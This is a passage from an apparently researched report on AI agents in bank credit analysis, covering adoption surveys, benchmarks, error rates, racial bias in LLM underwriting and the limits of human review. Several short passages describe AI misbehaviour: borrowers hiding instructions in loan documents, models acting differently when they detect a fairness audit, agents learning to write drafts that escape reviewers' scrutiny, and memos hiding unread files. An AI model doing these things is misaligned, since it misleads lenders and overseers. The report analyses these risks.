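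In the same survey, 54% of firms were piloting or using AI of some kind for credit risk. This figure and the one for agents don't show how many firms use agents in lending. The share of firms in both groups could be anywhere from about 6% to 52%, and even a firm in both might use an old scoring model for credit and agents only to write software.

The firms in the sample rated their own progress, and because they volunteered, enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond. Only 19 of the 352 had more than 50,000 employees, so the results are a weak guide to banks the size of Deutsche Bank or Industrial and Commercial Bank of China.

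Other surveys give similar figures for use beyond pilots. Newsbeast cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which 52% of banks had piloted agentic AI and 16% had fully deployed it. The Cambridge Centre cites one by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. Between a sixth and a quarter of firms therefore seem to use agents beyond pilots, but these figures cover every kind of work, not just lending. In the Cambridge survey, four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office.

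Most British banks may not yet use AI in their core work. In March 2026 the software company SaaScada surveyed 150 innovation leaders at these banks, and only 31% were actively deploying any type of AI in core operations or decision-making. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* also reports the company's conclusion that banks should modernise their infrastructure first, though SaaScada has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such infrastructure. Still, the survey result fits with other evidence that banks mostly start with work outside the lending decision.

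### The case for going further

Schram said ING's customers were pressing for faster decisions, while the bank had trouble recruiting mortgage assessors and more applications were falling outside its standard policy.

Cost matters most for small companies, because a small loan can take nearly as much work to assess as a large one. Suppose a bakery wants $300,000, and the bank expects to earn 2% a year on the loan after its own funding costs, or $6,000. If preparing and reviewing the memo takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, the work costs $4,000, which is two-thirds of the first year's income. On a $20 million loan, the bank would earn $400,000 a year, and three times as much work would cost only 3% of that. The bank may therefore reasonably reject the bakery without looking at its accounts.

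Suppose preparation takes 35 of the 40 hours and an agent cuts that to five. The cost falls to $1,000, and the bakery becomes worth lending to. Human review still takes five hours, but it is now half of the work instead of an eighth. The more cheaply agents prepare small loans, the stronger the financial case for removing the reviewer as well. A bank that began by using agents for drafting may therefore end up considering automatic approval without having planned to.

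Agents might also help a bank assess companies with little borrowing history. In the Cambridge Centre's report, Nouran Youssef and Karim Mouaffak of the Arab Monetary Fund argue that AI can use alternative data to extend credit to small firms and informal businesses. They warn that the same systems can reinforce exclusion if the data is biased or incomplete. Their argument is about what AI models in general could do, not how many more small firms have received loans.

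Chromik also argues that a shared system with built-in controls can make analysts follow one approach, when they might otherwise treat the same one-off cost differently. This is an advantage if the approach is sound. But an agent can take different steps each time it runs, so the consistency has to come from the templates, fixed calculations and checks around it.

The largest financial claims come from consultants that advise banks on AI projects. McKinsey says, based on its work with clients, that systems of several agents raise productivity by 40 to 80% for each use. It also examined 52 uses of agents in banking and estimated that they pay for themselves in about 10 months and return around 2.9 times the investment over three years, according to ANI's *AI could reshape banking economics as early adopters see nearly 3x returns*. Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could add more than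 $370 billion a year to retail banking profits worldwide by 2030 and beyond, according to The Business Times' *银行步入人工智能应用的关键时代*. Neither estimate is strong evidence of what a bank would gain by letting agents approve loans, because the 52 uses are not all in lending and the $370 billion covers every kind of AI.

### The sceptics' case

Gu Shu, chairman of Agricultural Bank of China, told a forum in Shanghai in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed definition of an agent. Some banks reported developing a few hundred agents and others more than ten thousand, a gap he blamed mainly on the lack of a common standard, as etnet's *【陸家嘴論壇】農行董事長谷澍：智能體定義和規範標準需要統一* (2026) reports. Westpac's count of five agents is also unclear. The descriptions fit only three different agents, and the total seems to count the two payslip agents twice, once for mortgages and once for credit cards.

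Alexander and Xiao add that banks lack a good way to measure the return on their investment. In the Cambridge survey, about 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it difficult to measure the value of AI. Forty percent said AI had increased their profits, and 43% had seen no change.

Among firms reporting higher profits, 39% had moved agents beyond pilots, compared with 18% of those reporting no change. This is weak evidence that agents raise profits, because richer or better-run firms may adopt agents sooner. The Cambridge Centre also warns that survey respondents were often likely to be the ones championing AI.

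McKinsey's own 2026 survey on AI also suggests a gap between productivity and profit. In the survey, 80% of respondents reported individual productivity gains, but only 6% attributed a significant share of their company's earnings to AI. This may be partly because saved time doesn't become profit by itself. If an agent saves a relationship manager five hours a week, the bank still pays her the same salary, so it gains only if she uses those hours to bring in good loans or if it employs fewer people. Westpac talks of "reinvesting" the hours in customer service, while Barclays is cutting about 5,000 jobs this year as it uses the technology.

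Running costs reduce the gain further. McKinsey expects that spending on AI models, computing and operations could reach 20% of labour costs. Praveen Raina, who heads operations and technology at OCBC, proposes judging a system by whether it makes banking easier for customers and work more efficient for staff. If it only gives the bank another system to run, he regards it as a burden.

Sceptics also complain that banks and journalists present pilots and plans as finished deployments. The headline about b1BANK is in the present tense, for example, but the article describes what the agents will do. Deutsche Bank's phrase "weeks to minutes" describes an achievement in one language and an aim in another. The Cambridge survey counts pilots as "active adoption", so its 52% includes firms testing one agent with a few employees as well as firms running agents throughout their business.

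The hours reported by TD and Westpac come from systems already in use, so they are stronger evidence than DBS's 30% target or a consultant's forecast. But they measure time, and a bank can save time while making worse loans. Deutsche Bank's project went live only in the summer of 2026, and a five-year loan made that summer could go bad as late as 2031. Until more of these loans have had time to fail, the best available evidence on loan quality is how well agents perform the analysis.

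## How reliable are AI agents at credit analysis, and how do they fail?

Good language models answer most narrow questions about a borrower's documents correctly. Agents that have to produce a whole piece of banking work do much worse in the tests published so far. None of these tests covers a company's loan from the request to the last repayment, so the evidence comes from related tasks. Newer models have also often overtaken the ones tested.

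### What the tests found

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gave small language models 32 real applications for credit secured on the applicant's home. Each application listed five facts about the applicant's credit, and the models had to approve it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For comparison, a simple statistical model fitted to several thousand similar applications approved 10 of the 32, refused 12 and referred 10.

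A single agent running on the smallest language model approved all 32 applicants. With its randomness switched off, it gave the same answers on every run, so a bank that tested only for consistency would have missed the problem. Chains of 50 agents failed in other ways. The chain on the smallest model refused 30 applicants, and the chain on a somewhat larger model referred 30.

Han chose small models because the test required control over their randomness, which the newest commercial models no longer allow. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurately a strong model judges an applicant. But the problem with long chains may be more general. On 32 invented financial cases, only some of them about credit, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 also gave less varied verdicts in a chain of 40 agents than it did alone. Later agents in these chains read only reports from earlier ones, so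 details that distinguish one applicant from another can be lost.

CredWise, the research prototype for consumer loans, uses a conventional scoring model rather than a language model to estimate the risk of default. That is sensible, since language models usually perform worse than established credit models on tabular data, according to the review of earlier work in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). Tiwari tested the scoring model on 56,311 loans that the online lender Lending Club made in 2018. The model missed 35% of the loans that defaulted and wrongly flagged 34% of the loans that borrowers repaid. Because repaid loans are far more common, about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms.

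The agent parts of CredWise did better in much smaller tests. The router sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component, and the best search method ranked the right section of the lending policy first for 26 of 28 questions. So the system could nearly always find the right tool, but better agents would not have improved its most important tool, which was mediocre.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of reading. Its 188 cases are based on questions that mortgage staff had asked a working chatbot, and each includes a bank statement and a loan application. Just over half the questions required using the application. The best of seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8 out of 100 overall, with partial credit for incomplete lists, and the weakest scored 38.5. Gemini answered 97% of yes-or-no questions correctly but scored only 72 when it had to list transactions, such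 as every unusually large deposit.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 complete tasks that junior bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet model of a company purchase funded mostly by debt. The researchers set the tasks with help from 502 current and former investment bankers, and 15 of the tasks were models of such purchases or of credit. The bankers needed five hours for an average task and 21 for the longest. GPT-5.4, the best of nine AI models, failed nearly half the marking criteria, and bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client. One recurring fault was that the files an agent produced for a single task didn't agree with each other.

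DBS only needs its memo writer to produce a useful first draft, which is a much lower standard than "ready to send to a client". The test also dates from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the figure of nearly half is probably too pessimistic now. The gap between the two kinds of task seems more likely to last. A model can answer 97% of yes-or-no questions correctly and still produce a spreadsheet that nobody would approve.

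### How far a test file resembles a real one

A corporate credit file contains much more information than Han's five facts or CredWise's 18. Three of the 18 are the interest rate, the monthly payment and the lender's own risk grade, so the scoring model learns partly from the lender's earlier judgement. The data also covers only loans that Lending Club issued, so it doesn't show how refused applicants would have done.

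MortarBench comes closer to a real consumer file. Real bank statements can't be published for privacy reasons, so Toles and colleagues generated artificial ones to match summary figures from 300 real statements. The artificial statements cover 60 days and contain 34 transactions on average. They are in a tidy format that software can read directly, whereas a real applicant might send photographs of three statements from two banks, with a page missing.

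The corporate tests use real companies, usually well-documented ones. Five of the 17 documents in the study by Gibert and colleagues are credit tasks, and all 17 use public information to describe companies with listed shares or a credit rating. A mid-sized manufacturer that wants a second plant probably has neither. Nobody publishes research on it, and the most useful facts may be in the relationship manager's notes. *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* lists managerial ability and governance among the factors bankers weigh alongside the accounts, and these are especially hard to include in a public dataset.

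Scores on public companies probably also overstate how well an agent would analyze private borrowers, because the model's training data may include facts about a public company that are missing from the documents it is given. It would lack those facts for a private borrower. However, a private manufacturer's business is often simpler than a multinational's. A bank can find out how well an agent analyzes its borrowers only by testing it on the bank's own past credit files.

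### Ways an agent can go wrong

Agents seem to misunderstand numbers more often than they miscopy them. Toles and colleagues examined all 36 wrong answers that Gemini gave to the questions about lists of transactions. In a third of them, it misjudged what a transaction was, for example by treating a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In another 28%, it failed to match values, as when it accepted rent payments that added up to more than the rent on the application. Other errors came from false assumptions, such as that every wire transfer is international.

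Giving the models a standard US mortgage guide didn't help, and sometimes made them perform worse. Toles and colleagues think this is because the guide mostly covers procedure, while the models had trouble with questions like whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent. An experienced loan officer knows how to treat such a payment, but may never have seen the answer written down.

An agent can also invent a source. Suppose the manufacturer's memo says that demand for machine parts will grow by 6% a year and cites an industry report. If the report doesn't exist, anyone who looks for it will find out. A real report that doesn't contain the figure is worse, because the reference looks fine until somebody reads the report. Models tend to guess when they can't answer, and a memo template with a compulsory "market outlook" section makes a guess more likely.

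Omitted risks are harder to test for. In MortarBench, Gemini never left out a transaction that belonged in a list, though it added at least one wrong transaction in 37% of the list questions. This offers limited reassurance to lenders worried about omissions, because every question specified what to look for. An agent writing a memo has to identify lawsuits as something to search for. In a chain of agents, one may also leave a lawsuit out of its summary, so the later agents don't receive that information.

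An agent may also fail to mention that it couldn't do part of the job. Suppose it can't open the file with the third year of the manufacturer's accounts, and it writes in the memo that the company's margins are "consistent", based on the other two years. The credit risk manager would naturally assume the agent had read all three.

That memo would also show how confident wording can hide thin evidence. As a partial remedy, Toles and colleagues asked each model to state its assumptions and rate its confidence in every transaction from 1 to 5, then discarded the transactions rated below 5. This improved the scores of six of the seven models, raising Gemini's to 83.6, but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 80.7 to 77.8. A model's confidence ratings are therefore useful, provided that the bank has tested them on the model it uses. Reviewers could start with the items that got low ratings.

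Inconsistency across repeated runs may be a smaller problem with strong models than people expect. Han ran 32 cases through Claude Opus 5 a total of 960 times, and only one answer differed from the model's usual answer for that case. In that run, the model referred a clear approval and gave a reasonable explanation, a single late payment. A reviewer who saw only that run would have had no reason to suspect that the model approved the case in every other run.

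Updates to the model caused more change. Han compared four releases of Claude Opus over 185 days, and from the third release onwards the usual verdict differed from the original on about three of the 32 cases, always towards caution. Ordinary scoring models have the same weakness. Refitting a simple one on more data changed 23 of 1,937 decisions, though its overall accuracy was almost unchanged. But a bank decides when to refit its own scoring model, while an outside supplier decides when to release or withdraw a language model.

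These errors are accidental, but a borrower could also try to cause one by hiding instructions to the AI in the documents it submits.

### How small errors add up

DBS says its agents perform more than 70 tasks for each memo. If a system takes 70 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 70 are right is about 49% (0.99^70). At 99.9% per step, it is about 93%. These per-step rates are assumptions, since DBS has not given reliability figures for its system.

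The same arithmetic helps explain why rare errors spoiled so many of the investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked. A memo with 25 independent claims, each 98% reliable, has a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

Real errors are correlated, however. Toles and colleagues made two versions of the documents for each question and its correct answer. Gemini got the second version wrong 76% of the time when it had got the first wrong, but only 7% of the time when it had got the first right. They conclude that most errors come from false beliefs that the model applies repeatedly, and far fewer from random slips.

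If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, 100 memos of 70 steps each will contain 70 errors on average. About 51 of the memos will be affected if the errors are independent, but only 10 if errors always come seven to a memo, though those 10 will be very poor. A single mistake about earnings could cause such a cluster, because the debt multiple, the covenant levels and the recommendation all depend on earnings. Even if the agent carried out the later steps perfectly, the results would be wrong.

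A single AI system can also repeat the same error across many borrowers. If it misjudges truck sales when assessing 20 haulage companies, all 20 memos can be wrong in the same direction. When 20 analysts do the assessments, some will be too generous about truck sales and others too strict, so the bank's estimate of its total risk may still be roughly right.

The simple calculation also overstates the chance of errors because it leaves out checks. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, for instance when a calculation fails and they try again. If checks catch 80% of errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% per step to 0.2%, and the chance of an error-free memo rises from 49% to 87%. But this assumes that checks are equally likely to catch every error. A checker that runs on the same model may make the same false assumption that caused the error. Running the same check several times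 worked well on the errors planted in Liu's artificial memos, but it is likely to work less well on errors that come from the model's own false assumptions.

Some errors also matter more than others. A wrong founding date is embarrassing, but a wrong earnings figure can cost the bank $20 million. A bank would learn more by sampling finished memos and counting how many contain an error large enough to change the decision than by multiplying the accuracy rates of individual steps.

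### Unequal treatment of applicants

An agent can also misjudge some groups of people more than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which used real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants.

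*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the updated version of the study, covers eight models and finds that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Names and cities that only hinted at race also produced gaps. Hispanic and older applicants fared worse too, though the gap was smaller for Hispanic applicants than for Black applicants. There was no strong evidence of a difference between men and women.

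Higher risk doesn't explain the gap, because Black and white borrowers in a separate set of real loans fell behind on payments at similar rates. When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the average gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) worry that such an instruction hides the bias without removing it. They tested the versions of open models current in July 2024. Anyone can inspect the inner workings of these models. One model offered Black applicants with low credit scores higher interest rates than white applicants, but was more confident about approving the Black applicants. A lender that tested only approvals would have missed the difference in rates. Cook and Kazinnik then adjusted the models' internal calculations to counteract the influence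 of race, which narrowed the gap in loan terms by a third on average and by up to 70%. A bank can do this only with a model it runs itself.

Newer models seem to show less demographic bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them on invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled race and gender. The models rated, approved and ranked candidates for loans, jobs and medical attention. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable gap between groups. Candidates at the top of a list did slightly better, and this effect was at least comparable to that of any demographic difference. A lender that asks a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the list and repeat the ranking.

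The results may be better because models recognise the test. *FairFund-Bench*, a 2026 study of how models share out charitable aid, argues that audits like it can get different results depending on how obvious they are, because models change their behaviour when they detect an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when models were asked what a request was for, they called the obvious comparisons a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. In disguised rankings, models volunteered this only 2% of the time, and no reliable gap appeared there either. Recognition alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, although the lending part of the test was too small to rule out a modest gap in rankings.

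Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names associated with Black or white people, and found no gap in its decisions. Yet the model still carried information about race internally, and when they artificially strengthened that signal at certain points, nearly all the decisions they targeted reversed. This shows that the model's fairness is fragile, not that it discriminates in normal use, where nobody strengthens the signal. A small amount of further training was also enough to produce consistent bias, so a bank that adapts a model should repeat the fairness test afterwards.

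Models can treat people differently based on their names even when the task involves no lending decision. Toles and colleagues asked seven models which deposits in a bank statement might be of foreign origin, and added transfers that differed only in the sender's name. The models flagged 16% of transfers from senders with English personal names and 74% of those from senders with non-English ones. For names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, the figure was 92%. Using the confidence ratings described earlier reduced the gap between English and non-English names from 58 to 33 percentage points on average, and eliminated it for GPT-5.5.

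A lender could easily overlook this kind of bias because the agent only prepares the file and a person makes the final decision. An applicant whose sister sends money under a Chinese name may have to explain the deposit, while another applicant with a similar deposit doesn't. The person deciding would see only that the first file has a query on it. These experiments all concern individuals, but corporate loan files also contain names and addresses, which might affect how an agent describes the quality of a company's management. A bank could test for this by changing only the directors' names and comparing the two memos.

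### No record yet of how the loans turn out

The most important evidence would be a comparison of default rates on similar loans that banks assessed with and without agents, but no bank described so far has published one. Banks and their advisers mostly publish results about speed. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) re-examined McKinsey's account of a pilot in which agents drafted credit memos at a retail bank. McKinsey's account reported productivity gains of 20 to 60% and credit decisions about 30% faster, but gave no measure of fairness or transparency.

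One reason for the gap is that companies rarely default in the first months of a loan, when they still have the money they borrowed. Recent loans are hard to use as evidence even in consumer lending. For CredWise, Tiwari counted only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off. That left a third as many loans from 2018 as from 2017, probably because many of the 2018 loans were still running. Loans that finish early may not be typical of the rest.

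The other reason is that a bank has too few defaults to compare. Suppose it has 500 loans to mid-sized companies, and 10 of them (2%) default in a normal year. If agents made the bank's judgement worse and the rate rose to 2.5%, it would see 12 or 13 defaults, and it could not tell the increase from bad luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year, the bank would need roughly 14,000 loans assessed with agents and another 14,000 without. Few banks have that many comparable corporate loans. A recession would make the agents' effect even harder to isolate, as would any tendency to give them the easier cases.

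Some indirect evidence comes from mortgages. Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest interest rates for loans that lenders had already made. The suggested rates helped predict which borrowers would fall behind, even after accounting for the rates the lenders had charged. This suggests that a language model can pick up something useful about risk. But the study tested only one model's pricing of approved loans, so it provides no evidence about the applicants the lenders turned away.

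Banks can start learning how reliable an agent is before the 2030s by giving it old loan files, with everything after the decision date removed, and checking whether it identifies the borrowers that later failed. The model's training data may include accounts of those failures, so small private companies make better test cases than famous bankruptcies. Banks can also watch new loans for early signs of trouble, such as late payments and broken covenants, which usually come well before a default.

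## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors and introduce others. In three field studies of lending, people who could depart from an algorithm's advice improved on it on average, though in one study they made more than four in ten loans less profitable. None of the three measured the catch rate, which is the share of errors that bankers find in a credit memo written by an AI agent. Reviewers could perform quite differently on memos than they did in these studies, because checking a memo is a different task from responding to a score.

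### Checking a draft and writing one

Suppose a food wholesaler asks for $10 million. A note on page 94 of its accounts discloses that the wholesaler has guaranteed $6 million of a sister company's debt. The agent writes a memo with correct figures and a source for each, but leaves out the guarantee.

An analyst writing the memo herself would have gone through the notes to fill in the bank's template, so she would have had a fair chance of finding the guarantee. A reviewer can compare the memo's figures with the cited pages, question the adjustments to earnings and consider whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, but each of these checks starts from something in the draft. To find the guarantee, she has to read the accounts independently of the draft, which means redoing some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

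She may also struggle to set aside the draft's conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe two relevant biases in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring bias makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The paper also cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations, both of which a credit memo is supposed to have, as a sign of accuracy.

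Credit risk managers have always reviewed memos that somebody else wrote, but that person had read the borrower's accounts and could answer questions about them. If an AI agent writes the memo and the relationship manager only reviews the draft, possibly nobody at the bank has read the accounts in full.

### Where human judgement improved on the algorithm

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. The suppliers used a platform whose AI model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half received a "slider" that let them adjust the limit based on their own expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's recommendation.

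The slider led lenders to move 18% further from the model's recommendations than the control group did. Over the next two months, their customers' payment defaults also fell by 13% more than the control group's. A default meant that a bill due in one month was late in the next, which is much milder than a company failing to repay a bank loan.

Nearly all the benefit came from obscure customers, private companies without a social media account. For private companies that had one, the model alone did just as well. This suggests that people helped by supplying facts the model lacked. For example, a supplier may know from a phone call that a struggling customer intends to pay. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more orders. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to increase sales. Costello sits on the platform's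 advisory board. Two months is also too short to say much about loans that run for years.

A Chinese lender to small businesses provides evidence from actual loans. It let an AI system make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back, partly because it wanted customers whose data were less informative. The AI now recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer decides after interviewing the applicant online for about half an hour. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI's recommendations.

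That is a gain of about 9%, but the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans, and the largest losses were bigger than the largest gains. The officers did better when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as a borrower's children being willing to help repay. The estimate of earnings under the AI's terms assumes, among other things, that borrowers would have defaulted just as often.

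For credit memos, the direction of the officers' corrections matters more than the average. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved, while the company told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely refused a loan the AI had approved. So the study mostly measures how well people spot good applicants the AI would have refused. It has very little evidence on how well they stop bad loans the AI recommends, which is what a credit risk manager reading an over-optimistic memo has to do.

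In the third study, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

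Evaluators made the best decisions when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with its reasons, for example if it recommended refusal but most of the factors it highlighted were favourable. Showing evaluators the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but made their disagreements more accurate. The explanations mainly helped them avoid turning away good borrowers.

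This is less encouraging for AI-written memos than it seems. Memo systems' checks for conflicts between text and figures are useful, but they also remove a clue that helped Wang's evaluators find errors. If a memo repeats the same mistake on every page, the reviewer has no contradiction to notice.

### Where it made results worse

People can also fail by ignoring good advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's numerical risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold. Participants shown the best threshold were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full score.

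The full score contained more information but improved accuracy by only about 2 points. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that ideal use of the score would have added another 10. The applications contained no useful information beyond what the AI had already used, so overriding it on a hunch was usually a mistake. In real corporate lending, the banker may have information the AI lacks, for example from visiting the borrower's factory.

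*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans assessed by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on complex and risky ones. The experiment shows that complexity alone is not a reason to prefer a human, though banks often assume that people should take the hard cases. It doesn't show whether human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors, because nobody reviewed the algorithm's work.

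Incentives and fatigue also make human reviewers less effective. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during peak hours or around public holidays. In July 2024 the lender began to count loan quality explicitly in officers' evaluations. After that, personal ties and targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more. A relationship manager with a lending target who reviews a memo about her own client is in a similar position to the officers who were behind on their numbers.

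Reviewers may not stop discrimination either, even when warned about it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. About half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, and the rest worked in human resources and chose whom to hire. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The second group followed its AI's advice just as often as the first, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

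The loans were small sums in an economic game, and the bankers earned whatever their chosen applicant paid back, so some may have cared more about repayment than fairness. But real banks have a similar incentive. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

All these experiments used scores or short recommendations. There is little evidence on language models, which write arguments. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested two ways of showing people a language model's analysis alongside an AI prediction of someone's income or risk of reoffending. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy or on how well people judged when to trust the prediction.

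Two trials inside banks should provide more evidence. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su et al., 2025) registers a trial with 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers get an assistant built on general AI models, and the trial will compare the officers' approval rates and loan performance. It is due to end in September 2027. In *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, Castro et al. (2026) plan to measure the quality of officers' credit assessments at a bank that has a generative AI tool. Their main question is whether a designated colleague in a branch helps others use the tool.

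### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem will get worse the longer people do this work. They argue that overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the underlying task, and that relying on AI weakens all three. People who no longer do a task get less practice at it. People who approve a long series of good outputs stop looking closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Overseers are then least prepared for the rare cases where they are needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

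A newer worry is that agents could learn to write drafts that get less scrutiny, even though nobody intended them to. If developers treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the agent would learn to write more of them.

The lending evidence supports parts of this argument. The officers in Chen's study did worse when they were busy, and the bankers in Gaudeul's study followed a biased adviser despite the warning. But the specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study relied on the AI too little, and in the three field studies human judgement still helped on average. None of these studies tracked the same people for years to see whether their skill declined, so the claim that oversight itself degrades the overseer is plausible but unproven in lending. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from people who wrote essays,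 used chatbots or supervised coding agents, and some of it is self-reported.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine's user assesses the results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise a chain of actions she didn't watch. A memo written by an agent falls between the two, since the reviewer can assess the document but didn't watch the agent choose what to read.

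In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who oversee coding agents as part of their daily work. Most had at least seven years' programming experience. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it as it ran and inspected the finished code. But reviewing large amounts of code they hadn't written was hard, so they took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the result as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

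Bankers could easily take the same shortcut. If software marks every number in a memo as matching its source, a reviewer may treat the whole memo as checked, even though the software has confirmed only that the numbers were copied correctly. Bankers also get much slower feedback than developers, who can often find out within minutes that code doesn't run.

This evidence is limited and comes from another profession. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews, and Samir Passi is an author of both studies, so the interviews are not independent support for Mitchell and colleagues. Still, the developers took shortcuts even though they were experienced and understood the technology well.

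### A better agent with a worse reviewer

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 memos and 5% of them contain a material error. Reviewers catch 60% of the 50 bad memos, so 20 get through. The bank then buys a better agent that makes material errors in only 2% of drafts. Its reviewers notice that the drafts are nearly always fine and stop checking, so all 20 bad memos in the next 1,000 get through, and the loan files are no more accurate than before.

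If a share *e* of drafts contain errors and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, the share of all drafts that get through with errors is *e* × (1 − *c*). With the better agent, any real checking would have improved on the old result. At a catch rate of 30%, 14 bad memos would get through.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model of effort to reach a gloomier conclusion. People have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a very good algorithm may produce worse combined results than a mediocre one. That could not happen in the example, because even if reviewers stopped checking, the new agent would let through at most 20 bad memos, no more than before. If it still made errors in 3% of drafts, though, the bank would be worse off than before once the catch rate fell from 60% to below a third.

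The catch rate can also fall when reviewers are just as careful as before. Suppose 30 of the original 50 errors were easy to spot, such as last year's debt in this year's column, and reviewers caught 27 of them. The other 20 were hard to spot, such as a missing guarantee, and reviewers caught 3. They caught 30 out of 50 overall, or 60%. If the new agent eliminates the easy errors but still makes all the hard ones, equally careful reviewers will catch 3 out of 20, or 15%, and 17 bad memos will get through instead of 20. A bank that expected the new agent to cut the number of bad memos getting through by more than half would see it fall by only 15%.

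Reviewers also introduce errors into sound memos. If they make a material mistake while editing 1% of the 950 sound memos, they add nine or ten errors to the original 20. Given Chen's 43%, this is a realistic possibility.

A second reviewer helps most when she checks independently. If one reviewer catches 60% of bad memos, she misses 20 out of 50. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would cut that to 8, if she were just as likely to catch the memos the first one missed. But the credit risk manager can see that the relationship manager has already approved the memo, and both may miss the same things, so the real figure is probably between 8 and 20.

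### Should a person review every case?

Reviewing everything an AI agent does is expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight often accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of a bank's AI customer service agent, while language model charges make up only 20 to 25%. These figures exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and aren't for lending. For agents used in taking on new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review only 10 to 20% of runs. If both estimates applied to the same agent, reviewing every run would multiply its variable cost by roughly four to eight.

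Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB uses this estimate to argue for selective review in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He would choose which actions to review by their effect on the customer, the money at risk, how easily the bank can reverse them and how uncertain the case is. A rejected loan might need human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions might not. MongoDB sells technology to companies that build agents, so it gains if they can run more agents, but Pan's argument doesn't depend on that interest.

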